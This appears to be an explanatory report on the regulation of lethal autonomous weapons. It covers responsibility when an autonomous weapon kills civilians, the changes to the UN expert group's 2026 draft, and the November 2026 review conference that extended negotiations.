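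On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the US military's scattered drone programmes under a single headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials plan to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command operating by 1 October. A new unified command needs authority from Congress, but the memo says that without legislation the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

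The command's approved mission stresses speed, scale and cost. A single headquarters could make review easier by keeping one set of logs and one list of approved conditions. It could also become a powerful customer with deadlines to meet, and the three approving officials would then have to resist pressure from inside their own department. The outcome may depend on whether the command can grant itself exceptions, which the reported milestones do not address.

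### Who is responsible when an assumption kills

The ICRC's example of the troop bus that returns to civilian use shows how responsibility spreads. The weapon kills the families on board because it was built to assume that a bus of this model remains a military objective for as long as the commander's permission lasts.

The designers who programmed that assumption knew nothing about these buses. If they disclosed the assumption, they have a strong defence. The Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* generally protects an American military contractor from liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about. A company that hid the assumption could lose that defence, although American courts also reject many claims that arise from combat.

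A tester who concealed a failed trial could face discipline or prosecution, but one who never considered that a bus's use can change has probably broken no rule. The approving official may have approved use against "military vehicles" without excluding those that are military only while troops are inside. That may be the clearest of these mistakes, but the usual penalties for it are political or administrative.

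The commander is the most likely defendant but would be hard to convict. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, directing an attack at civilians is a war crime only if it is intentional, and this commander believed that the bus carried troops. Some lawyers would interpret "wilful" attacks, which are punishable under Additional Protocol I, to include reckless ones, and national military law may punish negligence. Command responsibility, which makes commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes, doesn't fit well because a machine cannot commit a crime.

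The state is responsible under Article 91 of the Protocol for everything its armed forces do, and it may owe compensation for violations even if no individual is guilty. But compensation requires a violation, and there may be none if everyone acted reasonably on what they knew. States sometimes pay anyway. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air 655, without admitting legal liability.

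The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons leave a gap in responsibility. He thinks it is unfair to blame programmers for choices they could not predict or commanders for choices they did not control, and that nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Because he believes that fighting justly requires someone to bear responsibility for the deaths, he concludes that using such weapons is unethical. At the UN talks, Panama's delegate argued that states must preserve human control, partly so that a court can establish who is responsible for a violation.

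Those who think existing duties are enough reply that the law binds everyone in the chain, even when a machine carries out the last step. British diplomats told the United Nations group that focusing on responsibility at one point in a weapon's life could hide the controls applied at other points. Cases in which people made every decision can also end without a conviction. No American court convicted anyone over Iran Air 655, because criminal law often spares honest mistakes.

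The second argument is right about duties but weaker on proof. In 2023 an Iranian court convicted ten members of the armed forces over the Ukrainian airliner. Relatives of the victims dismissed the trial as a sham, but the court at least had a rule to apply, because the operator was not allowed to fire without an order. When the mistake is a number in a program, a prosecutor may find no broken rule and no one who remembers choosing the number. Pakistan's delegate said that nobody can establish individual accountability afterwards unless a system's decisions can be traced and explained.

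An armed force could narrow part of the responsibility gap by recording who approved each assumption and threshold, and on what evidence. Such records would not help when everyone in the chain was careful and people still died. The victims' families would then depend on a state's willingness to compensate them even though no one was at fault.

### What the UN expert group agreed

The UN expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report contains a "set of elements of an instrument", which states may later turn into a treaty or something weaker. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, summarised it a week later, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements cover the characterisation of the weapons, the law that applies to them,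 the need for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. The risk measures are based on a requirement that a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances can be understood.

The GGE on LAWS's draft of 18 December, *Rolling text* (2025), was more detailed in several places. The table shows what happened to its main limits before adoption.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Changes during 2026 |
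|---|---|---|
| Effects | No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires | The ban was still in the July draft, and the United States opposed it in September. |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Targets | Military objects only | The restriction was gone by July. |
| Scale | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | The number of engagements was gone by early September. |
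| Predictability | No separate requirement | The July draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. |
| Testing | Includes "realistic simulations" | The chair proposed dropping "realistic". |
| Manufacture and transfer | No making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September. |

Delegations kept changing the text until the end. Austria complained that a few had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, so the later drafts are only a rough guide to the adopted wording.

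The reversal of "human judgement and control" matters more than it seems to. Israel's delegate said that people could easily read the old phrase as meaning continuous human control over a running system, whereas people can exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. A United Nations transcript records Türkiye's statement that the new phrase sets no new legal standard. Singapore objected to a related proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout an operation. Its delegate said that air-defence threats arrive within seconds, too quickly for a person to intervene meaningfully. The ICRC agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon, but said that it does require people to control the weapon's effects in each attack.

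The group also disagreed about predictability. Russia's delegate said it was unclear what the four terms meant or how to apply them. Pakistan answered that a commander can judge a system's effects in advance only if its behaviour is predictable, and can rely on that judgement only if the system behaves consistently. In the United Nations session of 3 September, the chair kept the terms and added explanations. His later summary of the adopted report mentions understanding but not predictability.

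The chair sensibly wanted to prevent armies from using battlefields as testing grounds. But confining tests to simulations would exclude the physical ranges where glare, dust and interference show up. One delegation asked the United Nations group to restore the word "realistic", because commanders need confidence in the system before they can judge whether its use would be lawful.

The December draft also called on states to ensure that weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" contain a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises them. A remote off switch alone would satisfy that wording, but jamming would block its signal. Using "and" would require both measures, which would be safer for a weapon that may lose its communications link.

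### The review conference of November 2026

The report went to the treaty's review conference in Geneva, where 128 states parties decide by consensus. Support for negotiations had grown beforehand from the 42 countries that said in September 2025 they were ready to negotiate on the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), regretted that the final report left out some of the group's progress but considered it a sufficient basis for a treaty.

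On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward", and it does go beyond the group's old task of formulating elements. But Jurist reports that states put off deciding whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. In September its delegates had told the expert group that parts of the text misstated the law of war or exceeded the group's mandate. They had also said they would not support a new prohibition where existing ones already applied. In 2025 they had argued that the law does not require human control as such. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Britain agreed but said that people need enough control over a weapon's effects to comply with the law.

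Russia raised procedural objections and said existing law already governs the technology. Its delegate had said in September that there were no convincing arguments for preventive bans, that the weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Letting each state choose would make the rules hard to compare or verify, since two states could both claim control while one of them left every decision after launch to software.

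Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, mainly because governments wrote the laws of war without automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria also argued that a patchwork of national interpretations would weaken the law, and that more discussion without a clear aim would not settle the remaining disputes. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted a majority on this side, though Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

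The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. It wants negotiators to add its two limits to the expert group's elements. The first would restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, and the second would ban weapons that target people, including those triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. Besides the danger on the battlefield, the ICRC fears that police would adopt such anti-personnel weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. It also fears that armed groups and criminals would acquire them. For weapons that remain lawful, it wants mandatory limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. It told the expert group that such measures are already a minimum, because they set no maximum area or time. Canada disagreed, saying that the measures should depend on context and are not cumulative obligations.

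### What the rules leave open about doubt

The proposed rules deal with missing information mostly by keeping weapons away from situations where it is dangerous.

| Gap | Proposed rule that helps most | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Testing and an understanding of limits | Whether the weapon holds or guesses |
| Out-of-date data | Limits on time and area | How old a target record may be |
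| Ambiguous data | The ICRC's restriction on targets | How certain an identification must be |
| False data | Testing | What happens when sensors disagree |
| Unfamiliar input | Predictability and testing | Whether the weapon must detect it |

These limits are worth having. A ban on attacking targets that are military only because of how they are used would have saved the families on the bus, whatever the software assumed. But it would not protect the driver of a combine harvester that a classifier labels as a tank, because tanks would still be permitted targets.

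The December draft has no provision on doubt, and the chair's summary of the adopted report lists no rule on it. Neither the ICRC's two additions nor the Senate committee's list, as the Arms Control Association describes it, specifies when a system should hold back. The expert group came closest to addressing doubt when delegations disagreed over adding precautions for people and objects whose protected status might change. The US directive requires a weapon to stop if it cannot finish within its limits, but not if its identification of a target is uncertain. Under the law of war, the people who plan an attack must still presume civilian status in case of doubt, and weapon designers have to work out what that means for a machine whose camera is blocked.

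One argument against setting a default in a treaty is that no single default would suit every weapon. Singapore's air-defence system cannot hold fire at every uncertain radar track without endangering the people it protects. Negotiators could make holding fire the default when required data are missing, expired or contradictory, with an exception for defence against incoming munitions in areas cleared of civilian traffic. The United States might still object that this creates a new obligation. A national reviewer could make the same default a condition of approval under Article 36 without a treaty or US consent.
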